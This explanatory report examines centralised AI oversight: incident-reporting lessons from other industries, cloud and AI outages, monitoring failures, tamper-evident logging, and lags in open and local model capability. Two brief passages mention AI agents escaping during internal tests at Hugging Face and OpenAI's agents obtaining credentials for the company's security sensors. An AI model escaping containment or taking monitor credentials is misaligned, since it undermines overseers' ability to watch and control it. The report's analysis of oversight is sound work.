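More auditors should follow under a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

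These evaluators mainly study models and companies' safety practices, not what customers do. They could still help with pooling, because such access would let them check whether a company's monitoring covers everything it runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo stood to gain from the argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it, since the agents escaped during internal tests.

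METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may notice a weakness that the two companies share. But if more companies choose METR, any problem that its methods fail to detect could go unnoticed at all of them.

### Aviation, medicines and banks

Ansari looks to aviation, medicines and finance for lessons, because all three industries combine large numbers of reports from many organisations.

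Aviation offers the clearest example of the harm that separate records can cause. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

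Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Ansari recommends the same separation for AI, keeping reports apart from liability and making investigators independent of both companies and regulators.

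Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, radar and training have also improved. Voluntary reports, like the chatbot transcripts that users post, cannot show how common a hazard is.

Drug regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and can find rare reactions that no single hospital would recognise. However, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. If only 6% of the events in the nine-provider example reached the pool, the signal would fall from six standard deviations to about 1.5, which is too weak to trigger the alarm. Automatic counts would therefore be much more useful than a form that employees fill in when something worries them. Ansari favours the drug-regulation model mainly because the regulator runs the system,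 so a company that misuses AI does not control the collection of reports about itself.

Banks have the opposite problem, because they send more reports than the authorities can use. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation. This suggests that collecting reports was easier than acting on them, although the other 90% may still have been useful, since investigators may search old reports years later. Ansari views the system, which covers more than 200 jurisdictions, more favourably. It shows that identity checks on a vast number of transactions are feasible, and he credits international cooperation with containing evasion.

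### Privacy and competition law

Ansari considers monitoring individual AI requests legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and says nobody has settled how much of it privacy law allows. A request may come from one country, go to a company based in a second and run in a data centre in a third. Combining several companies' records adds more countries, and lets analysts learn more about a person than they could from any single provider's records.

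One reply is to share only totals, with a little random noise added. Differential privacy, which the *Urania* system uses, works this way. At the strong setting of ε = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count. If each of the nine providers added this noise to its own count before replying to a federated query, the 54 extra requests would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average, and nobody would notice them. If an encrypted joint computation added the noise once, to the total, they would be 3.2 standard deviations above average and would still set off the alarm. The joint computation takes extra programming, but it can determine whether a private system detects weak signals like this one.

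A total doesn't identify anyone, though, so someone still has to look for the group. The nine providers could each review their own 15 accounts without sharing names. But about 81 of the 135 accounts would belong to people unconnected to the group, whose privacy would depend on what reviewers may read and what happens to the reviewers' notes afterwards.

Sharing records may also raise concerns under competition law, because rivals can use the information they exchange to divide up a market or shut out a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unsure how much they may legally tell each other about distillation and want clearer guidance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. To address this concern, the Forum limits what members may share and how they may use it. The government could also state what it allows, as it has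 for banks. US law protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering under certain conditions. President Trump's AI plan proposed an official centre for sharing information of this kind.

These replies work better for totals than for names. A joint computation need not reveal how many customers any company has, so rivals would learn little they could use against each other. But a list of suspected copiers names competitors, some of which sell cheaper models. If all six members of the Forum acted on the same mistaken warning, a company could lose access to most of the leading American models in a day. Requiring each member to find evidence in its own records before closing an account would slow the response, but it would give the other five a chance to catch the mistake.

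## Cases in which central systems failed

When a hosted AI service goes down, nobody can use it until it comes back, so hardly any misuse goes unseen even if the provider's monitoring stops too. If only the monitoring breaks, or an intruder takes it over, people keep using the service while the provider loses track of what they do. Broken monitoring can go unnoticed for months, whereas customers notice an outage within minutes.

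Many of the best-documented cases involve general cloud services, which have existed longer than AI services. These cases are relevant to AI because AI companies rent the same machines and many businesses monitor AI use with the same security tools.

### Outages

Late on 19 October 2025, other programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. AWS ran three copies of this software in separate locations, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but by the time it applied its list, a newer one was in use, and it overwrote that one. Another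 copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that had just been applied. This left the database with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. The backup helped to cause the failure, since a single copy of the software could not have interfered with itself in this way.

The engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen so far behind that its attempts to reconnect to them kept timing out, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major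 outage*.

Ten days later, Microsoft made a mistaken change to the settings of Azure Front Door, a network that receives users' requests around the world and passes them to servers in its Azure cloud. The resulting outage lasted from 3:45 pm to 12:05 am UTC, according to Microsoft's customer alert *MO1181369* (2025). The Stack's *Azure network outage* reports that it affected every region. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that such a network carries traffic over one private system under unified control. A customer with servers on three continents could therefore lose access to all of them at once, because requests to every server went through the same centrally controlled network.

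Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites and blocks attacks on them, took ChatGPT offline on 18 November 2025. The fault was in an automatically generated file that Cloudflare uses to manage hostile traffic. It disrupted the company's network for several hours and also took down X and the website of the chief US energy regulator. OpenAI (2026) says that failed maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted its services on 23 July 2026, starting at 7:44 am Pacific time. The services began to recover at 11:16 am, but the supplier's automatic defences against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted until 2:26 pm.

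Accidents and operators' own changes caused all four of these outages. Routine maintenance can disrupt concentrated AI infrastructure for several hours as badly as sabotage, which may be the first risk a worried government considers.

### When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the leading AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed at overlapping times. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. The real overlap may have been shorter. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix after about 34 minutes, although it later recorded another period of errors.

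The problems with Claude and Grok probably had the same cause. They began within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am Eastern time. SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, is also in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but did not say where it was, and neither company has confirmed that the problems were connected.

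ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare said it was working normally. People locked out of Claude and Grok may have turned to ChatGPT and added to its load, but OpenAI's explanation does not depend on this.

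Coincidence is also more plausible than it first appears. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counted about 89 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 45 at OpenAI that month. If these had occurred at random and independently, the two companies would have had incidents open at the same time for about five hours:

(88.8 × 44.8) / 744 hours in January ≈ 5.3 hours

Most of those incidents were minor, so serious ones would overlap less often. But an overlap alone is weak evidence that the companies rely on the same component.

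The probable link between Claude and Grok matters more to customers who pay for a second provider as a backup. A company that switched from Claude to Grok that morning would have moved from one affected service to another, possibly in the same building. Ticong adds that programs tied to one provider cannot switch automatically unless engineers have prepared them to, and recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model.

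A later outage showed that AI services can also depend on ordinary office software. On 12 November 2026, a hidden fault in Windows disabled servers that handle traffic for Microsoft's email service. According to Microsoft (2026), the fault appeared only when planned maintenance coincided with traffic diverted from Teams and the busiest hours in North America. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft had encountered the bug before. The outage affected Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the connections that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's services reach customers' Microsoft accounts, according to *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026). Claude had two outages the next day, but Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Anthropic has not blamed them on Microsoft.

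### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, AWS reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. About 60 AWS services in the region went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also caused damage. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power to its equipment. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery.

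AWS divides each region into several "availability zones", separate sets of data centres that can replace one another. This works well against a fire or power cut at one site, but not when an enemy attacks several sites at once. Christian (2026) says in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the standard cloud backups failed because several sites were physically damaged at the same time. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and Amazon again asked customers to move their work elsewhere (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026).

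The strikes disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but whether the attacks affected its operations was not disclosed. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. There is therefore little history for estimating how often such attacks will happen, but a large data centre is a more obvious target than ten thousand laptops.

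Users can also lose access while every data centre is intact. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) records prolonged, government-ordered internet blackouts in Uganda and Iran in the first quarter of 2026. Local models still work during such a blackout, but in a power cut a laptop can run them only until its battery dies. Cuba's national electricity grid collapsed three times in the same quarter.

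### Ookla's count of disruption days

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, counted the days on which Americans filed more than ten times a service's normal number of reports. Four AI services had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

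Growth in users may explain part of this eightfold increase, so it does not mean that AI services became eight times less reliable. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that people filed almost no reports about Claude in early 2025. Ookla compares each service with its own median daily number of reports. If Ookla took the median over all 471 days it studied, and reports about Claude rose steadily, the median would reflect Claude's level in about August 2025. A day in March 2026 could then pass the threshold partly because Claude had gained many users since the previous summer.

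ChatGPT has the opposite problem. It already had a very large number of users in early 2025, so its normal level of reports is probably high, and a fault that produced five times the normal number of reports would not count. Without Claude, the total rose from at most six days in early 2025 to 12 in early 2026, which still suggests that disruption increased, but much less sharply.

Complaints also mix different problems. nocode.tech's *User reported AI disruptions surged* points out that people hitting a usage limit during a busy period can produce the same spike in complaints as people facing a complete outage. Business software that loses its connection to a model generates no complaint. The system that collects complaints can also fail along with the services it tracks. Downdetector had problems for about 22 hours during the Cloudflare outage, according to IsDown's *Outage in Ookla* (2025).

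Providers' own incident records avoid some of these problems, but companies differ in what they record. *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (Tomas, 2026) lists 55 incidents reported by Anthropic that month and none by xAI. Anthropic may have had more faults, or it may have published minor ones that xAI would not have mentioned. A regulator that ranked providers by reported incidents would give them a reason to report fewer.

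Luke Kehoe, the lead analyst at Ookla, argues that AI is becoming a "deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because customers depend on both the cloud company and the model provider. If a cloud company is available 99.9% of the time and a model provider 99.5%, and their failures are unrelated, a customer who needs both has a working service about 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). Availability falls only slightly in this example, but a failure at either company would now stop the customer's work.

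Neither measure would reveal a failure of oversight. Users complain when Claude stops answering, but they have no way of knowing that its provider's misuse filter has stopped working, and the few who benefit from the filter's failure would not report it.

### When monitoring fails and use continues

Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product that helps companies track how employees use online services, including AI tools, had unreliable sign-in data between February and November 2025. Microsoft fixed the fault but took another 14 weeks to disclose it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). Anyone who had relied on the data for an investigation then had to question their findings.

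This failure lasted for months, while the AWS and Azure outages ended within a day. An investigator may close a case after getting a plausible wrong answer, but would know to look elsewhere after getting no answer.

Late records do less damage than wrong ones. From 29 May 2026, Microsoft was slow to deliver sign-in logs for its business services, which the security company Abnormal AI uses to detect hijacked accounts. Pingoru's *Abnormal Security incident* (2026) puts the start at 4:27 am UTC, and Abnormal AI's *Account Takeover* (2026) reports recovery at 9:41 am the next day, 29 hours later. No data was lost, and Abnormal AI checked the delayed records afterwards. It could still discover a hijacked account, but the hijacker might have had an extra day to use it.

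Sometimes records never reach the central system. In October 2024, Microsoft told customers that a bug in its monitoring software had left gaps in some of their security logs between 2 and 19 September. Investigators could not fill these gaps later.

Customers can also lose access to their controls while their programs keep running. During the AWS outage, servers that customers had already started stayed up, but for about an hour and a half many customers had trouble signing in to the website they use to manage them. An open-weight model running on such a server could have kept answering requests while the company's staff struggled to sign in and stop it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that Azure's management websites failed on 9 October 2025 after engineers changed how traffic reached them. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026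 customers sometimes could not manage their firewalls and other network equipment. Some customers may have had other ways to issue commands, but they would not want to have to look for one during an emergency.

An outage can become a failure of oversight when one system depends on another for its safety checks. OpenAI's outage of 23 July also disrupted requests to check images for harmful content. A company whose application uses such a check has to decide in advance what the software will do if no answer comes back. It can let the image through (fail open), in which case harmful images may pass unseen, or block it (fail closed), in which case OpenAI's outage stops the application too.

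Failing open works only if the software can tell that the check is broken. AWS had designed its customer support website to ignore an account check that failed to respond. In the October outage, the check returned invalid answers instead, so the website locked out legitimate customers. Mistakenly approving everybody would have been worse for security and much harder to notice.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 disrupted both AI use and oversight. It affected Copilot, Defender and Purview. Companies use Purview to keep records and enforce their rules, and Microsoft also sells it as a way to monitor AI agents that can read and act on company data. Any agent that could still reach such data by another route might have kept working with less supervision. According to Microsoft, the Azure outage a year earlier also affected Purview and part of Defender. Companies that buy an AI assistant and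 its monitoring software from the same supplier will probably lose both at once from time to time.

### Exposed records and stolen keys

Someone who steals a provider's records gets the same information about users that the provider has, but is not bound by any of the provider's rules. The provider may still be able to oversee use, because it keeps its own copy.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the open internet, with no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. Visitors could have read and changed the database, so an intruder could in principle have altered the records of what users had asked. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

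OpenAI's records have leaked in smaller ways. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it, which protected confidentiality but left users without the service. In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed website traffic for OpenAI. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's platform for programmers, but none of their chats.

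In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a single stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft used the key to sign digital passes for its customers, and the hackers used it to forge them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the attack, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after the process caused a major outage.

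The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, about a month after it began. The department caught it because it paid for more detailed logs than many customers had and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs. The hackers were after email, but Microsoft now stores employees' conversations with Copilot in the same system, so a similar theft today could also reveal how people use AI.

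Systems built for surveillance are especially attractive to spies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers working for China had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and copied information the companies held because of court-ordered law enforcement requests. A database of suspicious AI users would have a similar appeal, since it would show a foreign government whom the authorities were watching and what they had missed.

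Employees can misuse access they already have. US prosecutors accused a Twitter engineer of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 for Saudi Arabia. A monitor can also be at risk from the system it monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security sensors.

| Case | Did use continue? | What happened to oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Many services stopped; servers already running continued | Some customers could not sign in to manage their running servers |
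| Cloudflare, November 2025 | ChatGPT and other sites became unreachable | A security measure caused the outage |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Disrupted for many users | Little use left to monitor on the affected services |
| Drone strikes, March 2026 | Stopped at badly damaged sites | Little left to monitor there; records without a copy elsewhere were at risk |
| Microsoft Defender, February to November 2025 | Yes | Sign-in data was unreliable, and customers did not know |
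| Microsoft sign-in logs, May 2026 | Yes | Detection came up to 29 hours late |
| Microsoft security logs, September 2024 | Yes | Some records were lost for good |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Yes | Outsiders could read and change the records |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Yes | Intruders looked like legitimate users until a customer noticed |

### Backups, separate logs and rules for suppliers

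Operators can limit the damage from outages. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were late. But a defect in Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, made one kind of login depend on a system in Virginia, so that login failed for customers all over the world. A backup region protects against a failure only if it can work without the region that failed, and the simplest way to check is to cut the connection between them in a test.

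A second region far enough from the war would also have helped customers in the Gulf. Laws that require certain data to stay in a country can rule this out, and companies have to pay for capacity they rarely use.

Since so many outages start with a faulty change, operators can also make changes more slowly. Cloudflare now applies configuration changes to customer traffic in stages, watches for problems and reverses any change that causes them, so a mistake first affects a small part of the network. The drawback for security companies is that an update that blocks a new attack also takes longer to reach everybody.

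Protecting oversight requires different measures. A provider can immediately send a copy of each log entry to another company, and set the storage so that nobody can edit or delete the copy for a year. It can also give each entry a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change its fingerprint and all the later ones, so an inspector with a separate copy of the latest fingerprint could detect the change. An intruder who controls the system could still add false entries from then on, but could not easily change earlier ones.

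The provider can protect the second copy from thieves by encrypting it and keeping the decryption key elsewhere, but losing the key would make the copy useless.

A cheaper precaution is to test the monitor regularly. Every hour, a provider could send itself a harmless message that its filter should flag, and alert staff if no warning appeared within a few minutes. This would quickly reveal missing or delayed records, but it would reveal wrong ones only if the test resembled the cases the monitor was getting wrong.

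The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider the risk of depending too heavily on one, and plan how they would leave a supplier that performs critical work. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical and fine those that refuse to cooperate. Their first list, published on the day of the Cloudflare outage, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic.

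The law could make a bank better prepared for an outage at its AI provider. It also requires financial companies to report major technology incidents, giving regulators a more consistent record than voluntary accounts do. But it is about financial resilience and does not require suppliers to watch for people misusing AI. A similar law for AI oversight would need to cover the monitoring itself, including how long it may be down, who must be told about failures and how soon. Such a rule would make a 14-week delay in disclosing faulty security data hard to defend.

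### Do large operators fail less often?

Large operators may well fail less often because they can afford more specialists and spare equipment. The AWS outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, about 0.17% of a year. A company running its own server could easily lose more time than that to a broken disk and a slow repair, although its failure would not usually coincide with everyone else's.

Case reports cannot settle the question, because they record failures without showing how many hours of normal service surrounded them. They also over-represent large failures. AWS says it commits to publishing a summary only after an incident with broad and significant effects, and nobody publishes a report when a dentist's office loses its server for two days. A comparison would need to follow large and small operators doing the same work, and count how many hours each user lost and how many users lost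 service at the same time. It would also need to count monitoring failures separately, including those that companies discovered themselves and would rather not disclose.

The reports also contain mistakes and omissions. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, includes Gemini in the September outage and says that the companies confirmed the disruptions, but Ticong found that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage. AWS's account of its October outage is far more detailed, but The Pragmatic Engineer notes that it does not explain why the recovery took so long.

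Organisations that own their hardware can still depend on a central supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in airports and hospitals. The computers belonged to thousands of organisations, but all ran CrowdStrike's software and received the update within about an hour and a half.

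## Measurements of how much capability runs on local hardware

Running a model locally avoids both central outages and central monitoring, but only if the model fits on the user's machine. The amount of AI use that could move off large providers' servers therefore depends on how capable models small enough to run locally are.

### What fits in memory

A model's parameters have to be in fast memory while it runs. Developers often publish them at 16 bits each, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB, more than any gaming graphics card holds. Quantisation compresses the model by rounding each parameter to a less precise number. At 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte, the same model takes up 16 GB.

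The card also needs working memory. Epoch AI calculates the total as

memory = parameters + cache + overhead

The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, which saves the model from repeating its calculations for every new token (a word or part of a word). Epoch allows slightly more than half a byte per parameter, plus about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead. On these assumptions, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 26 GB of memory and fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB for its parameters alone.

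| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | A few billion parameters, because other programs need memory too |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | 27 billion |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 40 billion |
| Apple Mac Studio with M4 Max chip | 128 GB | 200 billion |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1,128 GB | 2 trillion |

The limits for the gaming cards come from Epoch, and the others follow from similar arithmetic. Long tasks lower all of these limits. A model that reasons at length can write 20,000 tokens before it answers, which raises the cache to about 16 GB and leaves room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters.

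Speed is the other limit. To produce a token, the machine has to read every parameter it uses from memory, and Apple's M4 Max reads 546 GB a second. If a model used 120 billion parameters for each token, or 60 GB at 4 bits each, the chip could produce at most nine tokens a second. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, so it uses fewer than 20 billion parameters at a time. The same chip could in theory run it at more than 50 tokens a second. But the machine still has to hold all 120 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

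Users can exceed these limits by keeping some parameters in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slow, or by compressing the model further, which makes its answers worse.

### Open models that need a server

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but many people cannot run the best ones. The Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have about a trillion parameters. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, more than doubled the size of its flagship model with GLM-5, which has roughly 740 billion. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 needs about 500 GB of memory and GLM-5 about 370 GB.

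One server with eight H200 chips can hold either of these models in memory, though they are usually said to need a data centre. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could own one. Twenty gaming cards, costing about $50,000 at 2025 prices, would also have enough memory, but connecting that many is awkward and slow. Most people would rent a server instead, so a compute provider could still cut them off.

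Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can move some of a large model's ability into a smaller one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data, that model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's own Qwen of the same size, released four months earlier, had scored 47%. By May, DeepSeek had distilled a newer R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 61%. Its parameters take up about 4 GB when stored at 4 bits each, so it could run on an ordinary laptop.

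The alleged campaigns against Claude used the same method, so outsiders can copy some of a model's ability even if the provider keeps its weights secret.

### How far behind a gaming card is

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's top scores and measured the average time gap between the lines. The small models were about seven months behind on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and six months behind on an index that combines several tests. They were twelve months behind on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

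LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, when it was one of the best models in the world.

LM Arena, the only one of the four measures that relies on people's votes, showed the longest lag. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. However, the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

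Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies up to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. But scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba offered a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is small enough to run on an RTX 5090. The hosted version scored 144.9, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. The Qwen model was therefore ten months to a year behind, at the slow end of the 2025 range. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do worse.

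### How far behind open models of any size are

The lag is shorter when the open model doesn't have to fit on one gaming card. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

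The average gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Leading models improve in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to quite different lengths of time.

Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is smaller than the difference between the lenient and strict tests, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag on particular skills can also differ from the average. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

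Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, probably because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Companies with closed models sometimes don't release their best model, so published scores may understate their lead.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used that month to investigate the attack on its systems, did about as well as the best closed models from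 four months before its release. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

The second kind of test simulated an attack on a company network. One such attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model at hacking even then.

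AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Overall, it puts the lag for open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months. The estimate is based on a newer model, GLM-5.3, and on an index Epoch built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A Lyptus Research study found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does not give the lag in months in its overall assessment of GLM-5.2. It judged the model probably the best open-weight one at hacking when it came out, but significantly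 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

| What was compared with the leading models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models on one gaming card, general ability (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open models of any size, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open models of any size, separate hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
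| Open models of any size, long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for the better model |
| Open models of any size, index of hacking tests (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these studies measures the hacking ability of models running on a single gaming graphics card. The last four rows include models that need a server, so they don't measure how long a skill takes to reach a home computer.

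### How many everyday requests local models can handle

A model can be a year behind and still be good enough for most of what people ask. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested this on about a million queries. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, mostly about science and computing, and about 38,500 were exam questions. Every query was single-turn, meaning one question and one answer.

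The researchers ran the queries through more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and a win or a tie counted as a success. The researchers checked answers to the other questions against known solutions. They also measured power use on several kinds of chip to calculate the "intelligence per watt" of the title, which is accuracy divided by power. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

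Local models answered 88.7% of the queries correctly, counting only the most suitable of the 20-odd models for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71% correctly, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, answered 60% correctly.

Choosing the best of many models for each question after seeing the results can raise a score a lot. If three models each answered 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A user who didn't have the answers wouldn't know which model to trust. Software can try to send each query to the right model, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues consider it realistic for it to choose correctly 80% of the time. In their simulation with four smaller models, even perfect choices sent 19.3% of queries to a larger model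 in a data centre.

Success also varied by type of query. The best single model succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. The 88.9% figure might have been lower if the judge had compared the answers with GPT-5's rather than another open model's. The researchers also removed prompts in other languages and very long ones.

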